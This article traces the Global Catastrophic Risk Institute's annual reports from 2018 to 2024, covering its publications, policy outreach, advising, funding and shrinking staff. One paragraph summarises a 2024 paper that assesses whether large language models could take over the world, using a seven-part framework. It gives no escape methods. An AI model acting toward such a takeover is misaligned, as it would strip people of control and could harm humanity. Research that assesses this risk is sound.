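# The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's yearly "Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising" reports

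## The institute and its yearly reports

The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) is a very small nonprofit think tank in the United States. It studies global catastrophic risk, the danger that some event will badly damage or end human civilization worldwide. Examples are nuclear war, a severe pandemic, extreme climate change or an artificial intelligence (AI) that escapes human control. Its executive director, Seth Baum, published a report on the institute's work for every year from 2018 to 2024. In most of these reports he also laid out plans for the following year and asked for money to carry them out. The reports cover GCRI's attempt to grow, a period of work mainly on AI, and a decline to one core team member.

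Baum and Tony Barrett founded the institute in 2011. According to GCRI, they had met at a conference of the Society for Risk Analysis, an academic and professional society that covers all kinds of risk. Baum's *Curriculum Vitae* (2025) lists degrees in optics, applied mathematics and electrical engineering, followed by a doctorate in geography, which he finished the year after GCRI began. His doctoral work dealt with discounting (giving less weight to effects that are far away or far in the future) in climate change assessment. Barrett was a senior risk analyst, according to Futurism's *These Researchers Want to Prepare Us for the Post-Apocalypse*, and served as GCRI's director of research until late 2024.

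GCRI's work reflects that background. Risk analysis estimates how likely a harmful event is and how bad it would be, and decision analysis uses such estimates to compare possible actions. In GCRI's *2018 Annual Report* (2018), Baum called both methods essential for dividing scarce money and attention among the risks, and for judging an action that lowers one risk while raising another.

Asteroid deflection is an example of such a trade-off. A nuclear explosive could push an asteroid off a collision course with Earth, but a programme to develop such explosives could inadvertently make nuclear war more likely. In a paper listed in GCRI's *2019 Annual Report* (2019), Baum concluded that asteroids may be a much smaller risk than nuclear war, and that nuclear deflection may still reduce risk overall. In *AMA*, a question session on the Effective Altruism Forum (a discussion site for people who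 try to do as much good as they can with limited resources), he gave nuclear power as another example, since it helps against climate change but can add to the risk from nuclear weapons. A specialist in only one of these risks would miss part of the trade-off.

This is the argument for cross-risk work, meaning work that compares or connects several catastrophic risks, and it is GCRI's main reason for being a separate institute. Its ambition always exceeded its capacity. In its plans for 2019, GCRI wrote that it aspired in principle to cover all the risks but could work on only some for the time being. It listed seven topics: the aftermath of a catastrophe, AI, comparison across risks, nanotechnology, nuclear war, risk and decision analysis, and solutions and strategy. Baum also acknowledged in the 2018 report that donors almost always designated their money for a specific risk.

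GCRI has no central office. In 2018 Baum said this was an advantage in recruiting, because senior people often have settled lives and do not want to move for a job. GCRI (2020) reported that the COVID-19 pandemic had affected its operations relatively little, because the founders had built it for remote collaboration from the start and it was not paying for an empty office.

GCRI also has no charitable status of its own. It is a project of Social and Environmental Entrepreneurs, a US public charity that acts as a fiscal sponsor, receiving donations for projects like GCRI and handling their administration. Gifts to GCRI are therefore tax-deductible. In 2018 the sponsor's overhead rate was 6.5%, or $6,500 on a gift of $100,000. Baum described the rate as very low and cited it as evidence that GCRI was a cost-effective place to donate.

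### How the series took shape

The 2018 report was a summary in the literal sense. Baum first published it as "Summary of 2018-2019 GCRI Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising", and it condensed four longer posts on the institute's blog:

- "GCRI 2018 Accomplishments" went through the year's research, outreach, mentoring and organization development. GCRI called the year productive there, then qualified this as productive for its rate of funding.
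- "GCRI 2019 Plans: Global Catastrophic Risk Topics" described work that GCRI could do on its seven topics.
- "GCRI 2019 Plans: Organization Development" dealt with how the institute would grow.
- "GCRI 2018-2019 Financial Position" explained why it was seeking $1.5 million.

GCRI began the series as part of a fundraising drive, because Baum thought the institute had reached a "turning point". He believed that it had established itself in its field but was accomplishing much less than it could for lack of money. In the news log on his website, Baum (2026) has an entry for 1 December 2018 that reads "Lots of GCRI blog posts related to end-of-year fundraising."

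The next three reports kept the same title except for the years, up to "Summary of 2021-2022 GCRI Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising". Baum still used that name in the log on 7 December 2021. The following report, GCRI's *2022 Annual Report* (2022), has no note of an earlier title, so GCRI apparently adopted the new name with it and at some point renamed the older four to match. The 2018 report now has "Annual Report" at the top, which suggests a routine accounting of the year, and its old title, which includes the word "Fundraising", appears only in a note at the foot.

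After 2018 Baum put the details in the report itself instead of splitting the material into a summary and four supporting posts. The report's headings soon became standard. "Research" (called "Publications" in 2019) lists papers and essays, usually with a paragraph on each. "Outreach" covers talks, contact with governments and companies, and work on technical standards. "Community Support" covers help for other people in the field. It became its own section in 2019, the first year of GCRI's Advising and Collaboration Program, a yearly open call that offers advice, introductions and joint projects. "Organization Development" covers hiring, departures and management.

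In the question session, Baum explained how the four fit together. Nobody yet knows the best ways to reduce global catastrophic risk, so GCRI does research. It cannot take most of the necessary actions itself, so it brings its ideas to people who can, and learns from them which questions are worth studying. Community support increases the number of people working on the risks, some of whom then work with GCRI. Organization development gives the institute the capacity to do the rest. These connections also explain why the reports devote so much space to matters that an outsider might take for routine administration.

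Plans for the coming year come next. In the 2019 report they fill a few paragraphs, and Baum wrote that GCRI intended no major change of direction. By GCRI's *2021 Annual Report* (2021), the plans had the same four headings as the accomplishments, so readers can compare one year's plans with the next year's results. Baum made that comparison in 2021 and judged that the work had broadly followed the plan.

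A short fundraising section follows. From 2019 to 2022, it covers nearly the same points each year: GCRI's approximate annual budget, when its reserves would run out, what it could do with more money, and how to donate.

The reports do not quite match calendar years. Baum usually published them in time for the end-of-year appeal, and the 2019 and 2020 reports count publications "so far". Work from the last weeks of a year could therefore appear in the next report. The 2022 report lists talks in reverse chronological order, with two December events listed after the February ones, so those two must have taken place in December 2021.

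### The shrinking of the form

The 2021 report runs to more than 4,000 words, about twice as long as any before it and longer than the 2022 report. GCRI was then at its largest, and the report introduces new staff and thanks a long list of collaborators. The 2022 report has the same structure, but Baum described its plans as more open-ended than those of the previous two years.

By the next report, only the two founders remained. GCRI opened it by describing 2023 as a relatively quiet year of "learning and transition". A list of the report's key points on the website liveforever.club covers research, outreach, community support and plans for 2024, so the report still had most of its usual parts. GCRI planned to prioritize public outreach and helping the field spread to more of the world.

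GCRI's *2024 Annual Report* (2024) broke with the form of the earlier reports. It has fewer than 1,000 words. The first half is a letter from Baum, by then the only member of the core team, and the second half lists outputs under two headings, research and community support. It has no section on outreach or organization development, no plan for 2025, no budget and no request for donations. Baum wrote that much of the past year's work had gone into positioning GCRI to be more successful, and that readers should see the results during 2025, but gave no details.

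| Year | First title | Theme |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | Summary of 2018-2019 GCRI Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising | GCRI is at a turning point and wants to grow |
| 2019 | Summary of 2019-2020 GCRI Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising | GCRI reports a year of growth and a successful first advising programme |
| 2020 | Summary of 2020-2021 GCRI Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising | GCRI copes with the pandemic and plans to grow cautiously |
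| 2021 | Summary of 2021-2022 GCRI Accomplishments, Plans, and Fundraising | GCRI has a good year with a larger team and publishes entirely on AI |
| 2022 | 2022 Annual Report | GCRI responds to the war in Ukraine and considers a more public role |
| 2023 | 2023 Annual Report | GCRI, back to its two founders, reconsiders its direction |
| 2024 | 2024 Annual Report | GCRI has its smallest team ever and decides to carry on |

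### Where the reports appeared, and whether they continued

GCRI published all seven reports as posts on its website, gcrinstitute.org, where the "About" page links to the first six. In its *December Newsletter* (2022), GCRI also directed subscribers to that year's report. For the 2018 report, Baum wrote a companion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, asking readers for ideas and criticism as well as donations. In the later question session on the same forum, Baum referred people who wanted more detail to the 2021 report. Some of the intended readers, then, were people who already took catastrophic risk seriously and were comparing organizations that work on it.

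In May 2025 Baum announced a new website for the institute, gcri.org. GCRI posted a notice on the old site, gcrinstitute.org, directing visitors to the new one for current work and warning that the old site will probably go offline soon. That would make the series harder to follow, because the older reports link to one another and to dozens of supporting posts at the old address.

The 2024 report is the latest known, but the institute remained active afterward. Baum's log lists new GCRI commentary articles and a GCRI video channel in 2025, and the home page of Baum (2026) lists a symposium on world peace from March 2026, a report on militaries and catastrophic risk from August, and a continuing series on democracy. Neither page mentions an annual report for 2025. This is weak evidence that none exists, since the log also omits the reports for 2020, 2023 and 2024, and the home page focuses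 on research. Baum may have ended the series with the 2024 letter, or may have continued it on the new site without listing it among his personal news.

The reports need careful reading because they also ask for money, which gave Baum reason to present GCRI as both productive and short of funds. A reader can look up a published paper, but has to take Baum's word for the effect of a private conversation with a congressional aide. The plans were partly a list of options for donors to fund. In 2018 Baum warned that they covered more than GCRI could probably do in a year and that the mix of work would depend largely on funding. GCRI then did no work in 2019 on two of the seven topics, nanotechnology and the aftermath of catastrophe, and disclosed this in its next report. Later reports are often the easiest way to check earlier ones, which is the best reason to read the series in order.

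## What the reports list: publications, policy work and advising

Counting the publications in each annual report gives a rough measure of how far GCRI turned to AI. The count below includes everything GCRI presented in them as a new publication, including journal papers, technical reports, book reviews and forum posts. An item counts as AI work if GCRI described it as mainly about AI.

| Report | Publications | Mainly about AI | Other subjects |
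|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 6 | 2 | Nuclear war, asteroids, the long-term future of civilization |
| 2019 | 5 | 1 | Asteroid deflection, catastrophic risk in general |
| 2020 | 7 | 3 | Asteroids and conflict, estimating risk, COVID-19 |
| 2021 | 9 | 9 | None |
| 2022 | 9 | 0 or 1 | Natural hazards, space, nuclear war, pandemics, climate change |
| 2023 | 2 | 0 | Policy for all hazards, nuclear winter |
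| 2024 | 5 | 2 | Origin of COVID-19, climate change, the ethics of diversity |

That makes 43 publications, 17 or 18 of them mainly about AI. About half of the AI publications come from 2021, when GCRI listed nothing else. In the other six years, AI makes up roughly a quarter of the list overall and less than half in each year.

In the 2018 report Baum described the papers in prose, but GCRI's *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute 2018 2019 Updates* confirms the total of six. The doubtful item in 2022 surveys the ways nonhuman things can matter for their own sake. It covers ecosystems and art as well as technology, and AI is only one of its applications. A short paper on AI ethics on GCRI's blog, "From AI for People to AI for the World and the Universe", is missing from both the 2021 and 2022 lists, but adding it would not change the pattern.

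GCRI's publication count fell from nine in 2022 to two in 2023, partly because it changed what it counted. In 2022 it counted four popular articles and forum posts as research. For 2023, according to liveforever.club, it put commentary articles under outreach. These probably included the two articles that Baum (2023) described in *August 2023 Newsletter*, on housing and a highway extension in the New York area. Under the 2023 rule, the 2022 count would be five.

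### Publication delay and the missing AI papers of 2022

AI took up more of GCRI's time than the early lists suggest. GCRI wrote that AI was its primary focus in 2019 because most of its funding was for AI, yet only one of that year's five publications was about AI. Baum explained that many of the year's papers were still in peer review. He added that the team had been writing more slowly to keep standards high, and that he now thought it had been too cautious.

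Later lists support this explanation. GCRI's summary of its advising work in the first half of 2020 lists eight ongoing AI projects. Four of them match publications in the 2021 report: corporate governance, collective action, ethics, and a survey of projects to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with abilities as broad as a human's. The peak in the 2021 list therefore reflects work GCRI had begun a year or more earlier.

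GCRI wrote in its 2022 report that its research had "focused heavily on AI risk and related ethics issues", and credited continued funding from the donor Gordon Irlam, but at most one of the nine publications it listed was about AI. If publication delays fully explained this, the missing AI papers should have appeared in 2023 or 2024. The 2023 list has none. The 2024 list has two, but one is about large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which became a major policy concern only around 2023.

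Some of the projects seem never to have been published. GCRI's AI projects in 2020 included national security, expert judgment and one it called "safety transfer", and all three were open to collaborators again in 2021. No publication in the reports for 2022 to 2024, or among the selected publications on Baum's website, matches any of them.

Two other causes probably mattered more than delay, and one was the war in Ukraine. GCRI began 2022 with a series of research projects, and Russia's invasion in late February drew it toward nuclear risk. The talks it listed that year fit this account. The three that were plainly about AI took place between February and mid-April, and the later ones covered subjects such as asteroids, Ukraine and general ethics. An article for BBC Future or a forum post can also appear within weeks, while a journal paper may take a year, so writing about the war reached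 the 2022 list and slower AI work did not.

Staff departures may also explain why work that took up much of 2022 never appeared, though GCRI itself did not give this explanation. Robert de Neufville, who had worked on the collective action paper, left in December 2021. McKenna Fitzgerald, who led the AGI survey, and Andrea Owe, who worked on AI ethics, left at the end of 2022.

### What the AI papers are about

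The two 2018 papers were about skepticism and misinformation in the public debate over artificial superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Much of GCRI's later AI work was also social science and ethics. The institute did not build or test AI systems.

The *2020 survey of artificial general intelligence projects* is the most empirical of GCRI's 2021 publications. Fitzgerald led a team that looked for every group trying to build AGI and recorded features such as its size, location, type of organization, goals and openness with its code. The survey found more projects than a similar one GCRI did in 2017, though some of the increase may come from the team's improved search method. The projects tended to be smaller and more spread out geographically, and fewer released their code openly. More of them were in private companies and had humanitarian goals, and fewer pursued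 AGI out of intellectual interest.

The paper on certification starts from the problem that a company knows much more about its AI than customers or regulators do. A certificate can show them that a system, an organization or an individual developer has met some standard. GCRI described the paper as the first research study of certification for AI governance. The paper identifies seven AI certification programmes, some of them only proposals, and draws on research about certification in other fields to work out what makes it succeed. It also considers how certification might apply to future human-level AI.

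*Corporate governance of artificial intelligence in the public interest* covers nine kinds of actor that can influence a company that builds AI: managers, workers, investors, corporate partners, industry consortia, nonprofits, the public, the media and governments. Its main conclusion is that the best results often come when several of them act together. In GCRI's question session, Baum traced his interest in the topic to his earlier work on climate policy. Climate change and AI both involve very profitable activity by some of the world's largest corporations, and he thought people concerned with long-term risks had given corporate governance relatively little attention.

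The paper on collective action also draws on other risks. A single successful effort can solve some problems, such as deflecting an asteroid, while others, such as cutting greenhouse gas emissions, depend on everyone's combined efforts. Baum suggested that AI may be partly of the first kind, since one research group could develop a safety technique that others would readily adopt. In a dangerous race to build advanced AI, however, each developer has a reason to hurry even if all would be safer going slowly. The paper applies cross-risk thinking to a topic that donors would fund, so the 2021 list is less of a break with GCRI's earlier work than it appears from the count.

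Four of the nine items in 2021 were about nature, sustainability or nonhumans. One argued that phrases such as "AI for people" and "human-compatible AI" leave out animals and ecosystems, and that an advanced AI designed on those terms could do catastrophic harm. Another, led by Victor Galaz of the Stockholm Resilience Centre, dealt with farming. AI that manages water and fertilizer can help the environment, but it may have learned from data that do not fit local conditions, and a cyberattack on it could spread widely. The items counted as "mainly about AI" are therefore not all about an AI catastrophe.

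In the 2024 paper *Assessing the risk of takeover catastrophe from large language models*, Baum set out a seven-part framework for judging whether such a model could take over the world, possibly killing everyone. He found that the models of the time fell short on all seven parts and recommended checking future models against the same criteria. Much more capable models have since replaced those of 2024. In 2026 Baum still considered an imminent takeover unlikely, but acknowledged "some worrying uncertainty".

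### The policy work

GCRI's policy work turned to AI earlier than its publications did. Its largest outreach activity in 2018 was a series of discussions about AI and national security with senior US congressional staff and other insiders. Baum reasoned that AI was only beginning to count as a security issue, so early advice could shape policy for years. GCRI reported a "tangible impact", mainly greater concern about harmful unintended consequences, but named no bill, hearing or document that readers could check for it.

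GCRI needed people who knew government for this kind of work. In its *March Newsletter*, GCRI welcomed Jared Brown, previously of the Congressional Research Service, as a special advisor. By 2021 Brown was at the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, and GCRI credited him with an instrumental role in its work on US standards.

In 2019 GCRI took part in conversations about an International Panel on Artificial Intelligence, which France and Canada had proposed and which became the Global Partnership on AI. Baum said GCRI could contribute because it knew both AI and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which had a similar design. GCRI (2020) later reported outreach to the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence and to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), a professional body that also writes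 technical standards.

Baum and Owe joined the expert group drafting IEEE standard P2863, a recommended practice for how organizations govern their AI. They wanted the text to deal properly with catastrophic risks and with nonhumans. GCRI was still taking part at the end of 2022. It described these aims but did not say whether any of them had been reflected in the draft.

Tony Barrett, GCRI's director of research, led the other long effort. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) was writing an AI Risk Management Framework to guide organizations in handling the risks of their AI. Barrett began outreach to NIST in early 2021 with money from Irlam, and soon won further funding to continue through two other organizations, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative. By 2022 GCRI described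 itself as supporting an effort by several organizations, which Barrett led in his Berkeley roles. GCRI started the work, but other organizations share credit for the result.

In 2022, GCRI also answered a public request for comments on the US government's plan for AI research and development. Baum argued in GCRI's question session that such documents were worth the effort because governments were writing their first AI policies, which might stay largely intact for a long time. The reports show that GCRI took part in a good number of these policy processes, but they contain much less evidence that it changed the outcome.

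### Whether to tell governments about AGI

As GCRI did more policy work, it had to decide whether to mention AGI at all. Officials who understand the risk may act to reduce it, but they may also conclude that AGI is worth competing for, and some group may then try to build it without adequate safety or ethical standards. GCRI thought this problem might be especially serious with governments, because they develop AI as well as regulate it.

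In 2021 the institute interviewed knowledgeable people to find out when and how to raise the subject. Their answers depended largely on how they expected AGI to be developed and on whether they thought governments tend to respond to a dangerous technology with caution or with competition. If private companies will build AGI soon whatever governments do, staying silent adds little safety and loses time that regulators could use. If AGI is distant and depends on large public investment, talking about it could speed up its arrival.

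GCRI did not settle the question and published nothing on it. That same year, it worked through another awkward problem for outreach, political partisanship, and that work led to a public statement on the attack on the US Capitol. GCRI promised to make a "renewed effort" on AGI in 2022, but the 2022 report contains no mention of one.

By 2023, a small think tank could no longer keep advanced AI off the policy agenda by staying silent. GCRI (2023) described AI as a "hot topic in the policy world", partly because of large language models. The question of what to emphasize remained, because an official who already knows about AGI can still hear it described mainly as a danger or mainly as a race.

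### Advising and fellowships

The reports give figures for the Advising and Collaboration Program more regularly than for any other GCRI activity. People only had to send a short email to take part. In 2021, GCRI added a Fellowship Program to recognize outside collaborators who had made notable contributions.

| Year | Inquiries | People spoken to | Introductions | Fellows |
|---|---|---|---|---|
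| 2019 | No figure | More than 50 | 27 | None |
| 2020 | 60 by July | 50 | 13 by July | None |
| 2021 | 96 | 81 | 44 | 12 |
| 2022 | 73 | 48 | 22 | 4 |
| 2023 | 50 | 43 | 54 | 3 |
| 2024 | 28 | 23 | 16 | 3 |

In the 2021 report and in its *Summary of the 2021 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2021), GCRI claimed to have spoken with more than twice as many people as in any previous year. But the table shows 81 people for 2021, only 62% more than the 50 reported for 2020. The most likely explanation is that GCRI compared 81 with a narrower count. By July 2020 it had spoken with 36 people who answered its open call and nine more at an online conference, and 81 is more than twice 36. For 2019 the claim would hold only if GCRI left out people it had met solely in group calls, since it held 40 individual sessions that year.

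GCRI wrote in its 2022 annual report that it had spoken with 54 respondents, but its *Summary of the 2022 Advising and Collaboration Program* (2022) gives 48 people and 54 calls. The annual report apparently used the number of calls by mistake.

Despite both errors, it is clear that the programme peaked in 2021, when the team was largest, and then shrank. *Summary of the 2024 Advising and Collaboration Program* (Baum, 2024) reported only 28 inquiries. The exception was 2023, when the two founders made 54 introductions, the most in any year, after the rest of the staff had left. *Bio*, on Baum's website, gives a total of more than 300 people over seven years. The annual figures add up to about 295 for the first six, so his total is plausible if a small seventh round followed in 2025.

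GCRI's advising was also linked to its AI work. The first round of 2020 focused on AI projects, and GCRI paid a few participants small sums for substantial help with them. In 2021, 39 of the 96 people who wrote in were interested in its AI policy project, the most for any topic. Although GCRI listed no AI publications in 2023, about half of that year's advising participants were pursuing careers in AI governance.

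The programme's effect on people's careers is mostly unknown because the published figures cover contacts, not what happened afterward. There is firmer evidence that it brought GCRI collaborators. Ten of the twelve Fellows in 2021 had come through the programme that year or earlier, and four of that year's participants were due to present research with GCRI at the Society for Risk Analysis meeting. The later Fellows were fewer and worked on a wider range of subjects. One of the three in 2023 studied the psychology of AI governance. GCRI did not mention AI in connection with any of the 2024 Fellows, whose subjects were peace and East Asia, insurance and undergraduate teaching, and the growth of the field in Africa.

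## Budgets, funders and staff

GCRI's stated budget was very small, rising from about $140,000 in 2018 to a peak of about $400,000 in 2021. From 2019, Baum also reported how long the institute could keep running on the money it already had.

| Report | Annual budget | Reserves would last until |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | About $140,000 | No date given |
| 2019 | About $250,000 | Beginning of 2021 |
| 2020 | About $300,000 | Beginning of 2022 |
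| 2021 | About $400,000 | Beginning of 2023 |
| 2022 | About $350,000 | Early 2024 |
| 2023 | Not known | Not known |
| 2024 | Not given | Not given |

The 2018 figure comes from the companion post on the Effective Altruism Forum, where GCRI added that the money had paid for about 1.5 full-time workers. In its post on finances that year, GCRI wrote that it had used up its funds every year and that Baum had often taken pay well below the market rate to keep the institute going. Tony Barrett and Robert de Neufville, the director of communications, spent most of their time on other jobs unrelated to catastrophic risk.

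A year's reserves were therefore an improvement, but GCRI never built up more than that. Each December it had enough money for roughly the next twelve months, because it raised about what it spent each year, plus a little more while its budget was growing.

This made hiring hard. GCRI could promise a new employee about a year's pay, and each new salary meant the money would run out sooner for everyone else. At the end of 2021 it had about $400,000, enough for twelve months, and an extra $100,000 a year in costs would have cut that to less than ten. GCRI added one full-time person a year from 2019 to 2021 and otherwise grew through part-time and temporary collaborators. In 2020 it gave other reasons for this. It said that some of the people it wanted were not free to work full-time and that the pandemic might reduce donations. But short contracts also suit an organization with only about a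 year's funding.

### The $1.5 million appeal

In the 2018 appeal, Baum tried to escape this situation by asking for $1.5 million to employ Barrett, de Neufville and himself full-time for three years, with a modest sum left over for other hires and expenses. That is $500,000 a year, more than three and a half times the 2018 budget. GCRI had never raised more than about $200,000 in a year.

The amount was not extravagant for its purpose. The first large gift toward it, $250,000, was mainly to pay two people for one year, or about $125,000 each including associated costs. At that rate, employing three people for three years would cost about $1.1 million, leaving nearly $400,000 for everything else.

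GCRI's budget never reached $500,000. The stated budgets for 2019, 2020 and 2021 add up to $950,000, less than two-thirds of what the appeal would have provided over three years.

Fundraising went better than the budgets suggest. GCRI had little or nothing saved when it made the appeal, and by the end of 2021 it had roughly $400,000 in reserve, about a year's costs. If it also spent about $950,000 in those three years, it must have raised about $1.35 million. This estimate is rough because it relies on stated budgets rather than accounts, but it is close to GCRI's target.

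GCRI did not get three years of secure funding. The money came year by year, much of it for named projects, and GCRI spent it on a different team from the one described in its appeal. After the $250,000 gift, Baum named hiring Barrett full-time as the next priority, but GCRI did not report doing so in any of its reports from 2019 to 2022. It hired two more junior people instead. In 2019 GCRI was still seeking "up to $1.5 million", even though it had received substantial funding since first naming that figure. The next three reports set no target.

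### Who paid

Gordon Irlam gave the $250,000, which GCRI announced as a donation for research and outreach on AI. The donation equalled GCRI's stated budget for 2019. According to GCRI, Irlam also funded AI projects in 2020 and 2021, then gave $200,000 for AI work in 2022, more than half of that year's stated budget. GCRI also credited his continued support for its 2023 advising programme.

The two gifts of known size total $450,000. Granted AI, a website that lists foundations' grants, also shows $50,000 to GCRI in 2022 from a charitable foundation whose president is Irlam. That could be a separate gift or an instalment of the $200,000. The foundation had assets of only about $3.1 million, so GCRI's main individual donor could not easily have paid for a much larger institute.

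The other main source was the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which collects applications from organizations concerned with humanity's long-term survival. Independent assessors recommend grants, and donors, mainly the philanthropist Jaan Tallinn, fund them. In *GCRI Receives $140,000 for General Support*, Baum reported $90,000 from Tallinn and $50,000 from another donor, Jed McCaleb. SFF's records list two later grants to GCRI, $15,000 in the first half of 2022 and $53,000 in 2024, both from Tallinn. They list none in the second half of 2022, in 2023, in 2025 or in the main round of 2026.

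SFF had given GCRI nearly $450,000 by June 2022, according to the EA Forum's topic page *Global Catastrophic Risk Institute*. Adding the 2024 grant brings the total to about $500,000.

Irlam's two gifts of known size and SFF's grants before 2022 would account for about two-thirds of the estimated $1.35 million. The real share must be higher, because Irlam made at least two more gifts in that period. GCRI thanked many other donors, but it depended on these two sources. SFF's grants averaged nearly $150,000 a year from 2019 to 2021, then fell to a tenth of that in 2022 and to nothing in 2023.

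### How AI money shaped the work

Irlam's money was restricted funding, meaning that GCRI had to spend it on a named topic. The 2018 gift covered six projects:

- how companies govern AI
- AI and national security
- whether AI ethics favours humans too much
- how AI developers could cooperate instead of racing
- the governance of AI and of catastrophic risk
- help for people trying to enter the field

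All the publications on GCRI's 2021 list are about AI. They include papers on the first, third and fourth of these topics, so some of this work stems from a donation made three years earlier. GCRI wrote that year that its research had concentrated on AI "thanks to funding from Gordon Irlam".

Throughout this period, GCRI was asking for funding for cross-risk work. In 2018 Baum wrote that the institute had raised more in recent years by emphasizing particular risks, especially AI and nuclear weapons, but that this left many cross-risk questions unanswered. A year later GCRI said it would especially appreciate money for cross-risk work, but its funding leads were mainly for AI and nuclear weapons. An institute with a year's reserves can hardly turn down money for those two risks. Its few staff then spend their time on the funded projects, which become its track record for the next request.

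Still, Baum saw plenty of good opportunities in AI and was happy to pursue them, and several of Irlam's projects extended work that GCRI had already begun. The terms also allowed some work beyond AI. The governance project was to develop insights for catastrophic risk in general, with an emphasis on AI, and the last project could help people working on any of the risks.

The SFF grants whose terms are known were all for general support, so GCRI could have spent them on cross-risk research. It may instead have spent them on management, advising and other costs that restricted gifts did not cover, or chosen to spend them on AI as well. The reports do not break down spending by source, so there is no way to tell. Nearly all of GCRI's 2022 publications were on subjects other than AI, even though Irlam was paying for AI work that year, which suggests at least some independence from its funders.

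### Why money was scarce

In 2018 Baum gave three external reasons for GCRI's shortage of money: an organization has to be large to attract large grants, donors fund work on single risks, and government programmes avoid speculative risks. In the post on finances, but not in the summary report, he added that he had "not always been the most capable fundraiser".

Baum called GCRI's small size a chicken-and-egg problem, which is common among nonprofits. But neither of GCRI's main funders seems to have avoided small organizations. Irlam said he gave in 2018 partly because of GCRI's record on a "very small budget", and he hoped his money would help it grow. He also called it "one of the only US organizations working on these issues". SFF has recommended large grants for research led by a single person, including $258,000 for John Wentworth and $230,000 for David Lorell in 2025. In 2024 it recommended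 $424,000 for Global Shield, which had the same fiscal sponsor as GCRI and received eight times as much.

These funders all gave to GCRI, so their preference for large organizations may have been weaker than that of funders who did not. But a small organization could still receive a grant several times the size of GCRI's.

**Single risks.** This explanation has better support, because Irlam's gifts and most of GCRI's leads in 2019 were for particular risks. But the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED) is a good counterexample. It studies how to feed people after a nuclear war, a volcanic eruption or another catastrophe, and SFF recommended $979,000 for it in the second half of 2021 and $1,159,000 in the first half of 2023. ALLFED works across several risks but on one concrete problem, while GCRI offered analysis and advice on many problems. Covering many problems, more than working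 across risks, may have made GCRI's work hard to raise money for.

SFF's assessors may have had different reasons. The fund's public list gives the amount and purpose of each grant but doesn't explain the decision. It also omits unsuccessful applications, so the gaps in GCRI's record could mean that SFF turned it down or that it never applied.

Baum wrote that the National Science Foundation and other US government programmes generally preferred to fund work on risks they saw as more probable and less speculative. This is plausible, though he named no application that a programme had rejected for this reason. GCRI had once received money from the Department of Homeland Security, but through a limited programme that had since closed. GCRI also limited its options by generally not seeking money for work too far from catastrophic risk.

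Private funding for the field, however, was growing. GCRI had already noted "significant growth" in the field's funding in 2018 and was optimistic for that reason. SFF began in 2019 with about $2 million, and in 2026 it expected to distribute more than $63 million in its main round alone. A general lack of money might explain GCRI's early years, but it cannot explain why the institute shrank later, while the field's funding was growing.

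A review by Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker, suggests one more reason. Open Philanthropy named GCRI among the few organizations working on catastrophic risks broadly, alongside centres at Oxford and Cambridge. But it acknowledged that it did not have a strong understanding of how more money would reduce the risks, or of what the existing organizations had achieved. This doubt applied to the whole field, but it would have been a serious problem for GCRI because most of its policy work took place in private conversations.

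### From five people to one

| Person | Role | Joined | Left the core team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seth Baum | Executive director | 2011 | Still there at the end of 2024 |
| Tony Barrett | Director of research | 2011 | Late 2024 |
| Robert de Neufville | Director of communications | 2013, full-time from 2019 | December 2021 |
| McKenna Fitzgerald | Project manager and research assistant, then deputy director | 2020 | Around the end of 2022 |
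| Andrea Owe | Research associate | 2021, after an internship and contract work | End of 2022 |

In 2018, GCRI had the equivalent of 1.5 full-time workers. Baum worked full-time, and others, mainly Barrett and de Neufville, contributed small amounts of time. Irlam's gift then allowed de Neufville to go full-time, and GCRI said increased funding had enabled it to hire Fitzgerald and Owe.

In 2024, GCRI said it had peaked at five people in 2021–2022. Going by the arrivals and departures it announced, all five were there together only in 2021, for less than a year. GCRI also wasn't paying five full-time salaries, since outside money funded Barrett's Berkeley work on AI standards.

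GCRI did not replace de Neufville. It promoted Fitzgerald to deputy director and decided to "let the dust settle" before hiring anyone. A year later the budget was down to $350,000. GCRI, which had appealed for $1.5 million four years earlier, wrote that it was not seeking money to expand the team, though it would value the opportunity if one arose. It wanted funds to continue its current operations and work with outside collaborators.

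The mood among donors had also changed after the cryptocurrency company FTX collapsed in November 2022 amid allegations of fraud. Its philanthropic arm, the FTX Future Fund, had briefly been a major funder of work on catastrophic risk. GCRI responded with a Statement on the Ethics of Funding Sources, which argued that some sources of money are ethically and legally better than others, and that organizations should therefore judge a prospective funder before accepting a grant. GCRI did not list FTX among its funders in the 2022 report, and it did not give the collapse as a reason for dropping its plans to expand. Its possible move toward public outreach would have been reason enough to put off hiring.

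The 2022 report announced Owe's departure but not Fitzgerald's. In January 2023, after both had left, GCRI said in a statement that it was unhappy that its remaining team was all white men from very similar backgrounds.

GCRI does not seem to have let anyone go for lack of money. It said that de Neufville and Owe were leaving for other activities, and it had about a year's reserves at the time of each departure. Insecure funding may have made the jobs less attractive, but none of those who left gave that reason publicly. GCRI did not refill the posts. Paying two fewer salaries would have made its reserves last well beyond early 2024, which may be how it got through 2023 without a grant from SFF.

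Barrett stepped down as director of research for a different reason. In late 2024 he became a senior technical advisor at the Department of Homeland Security's National Risk Management Center, and GCRI said he could not remain director while holding the government post. He stayed on as a senior advisor to the institute.

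## GCRI's judgement of itself and what outsiders said

In 2018 Baum attributed GCRI's small size mainly to how donors and government programmes chose what to fund. In GCRI's 2024 report, after Barrett had left and Baum was the only member of the core team, he wrote, "I take full responsibility for this." The reports in between mostly describe GCRI's work favourably, with one clear admission of a mistake.

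### From "turning point" to "full responsibility"

At its 2018 "turning point", GCRI believed its models of nuclear war risk were the most detailed ever made public. It also thought its effect on the risks depended more on putting its knowledge into practice than on understanding them better. By that standard, the number of papers it publishes is a poor measure of its success.

GCRI called 2019 a year of growth, although it published slightly less than the year before. In the same report, it said it might have been too cautious about publishing. It also said that growth had slowed its work, because Robert de Neufville needed time to get up to speed in his first full-time year.

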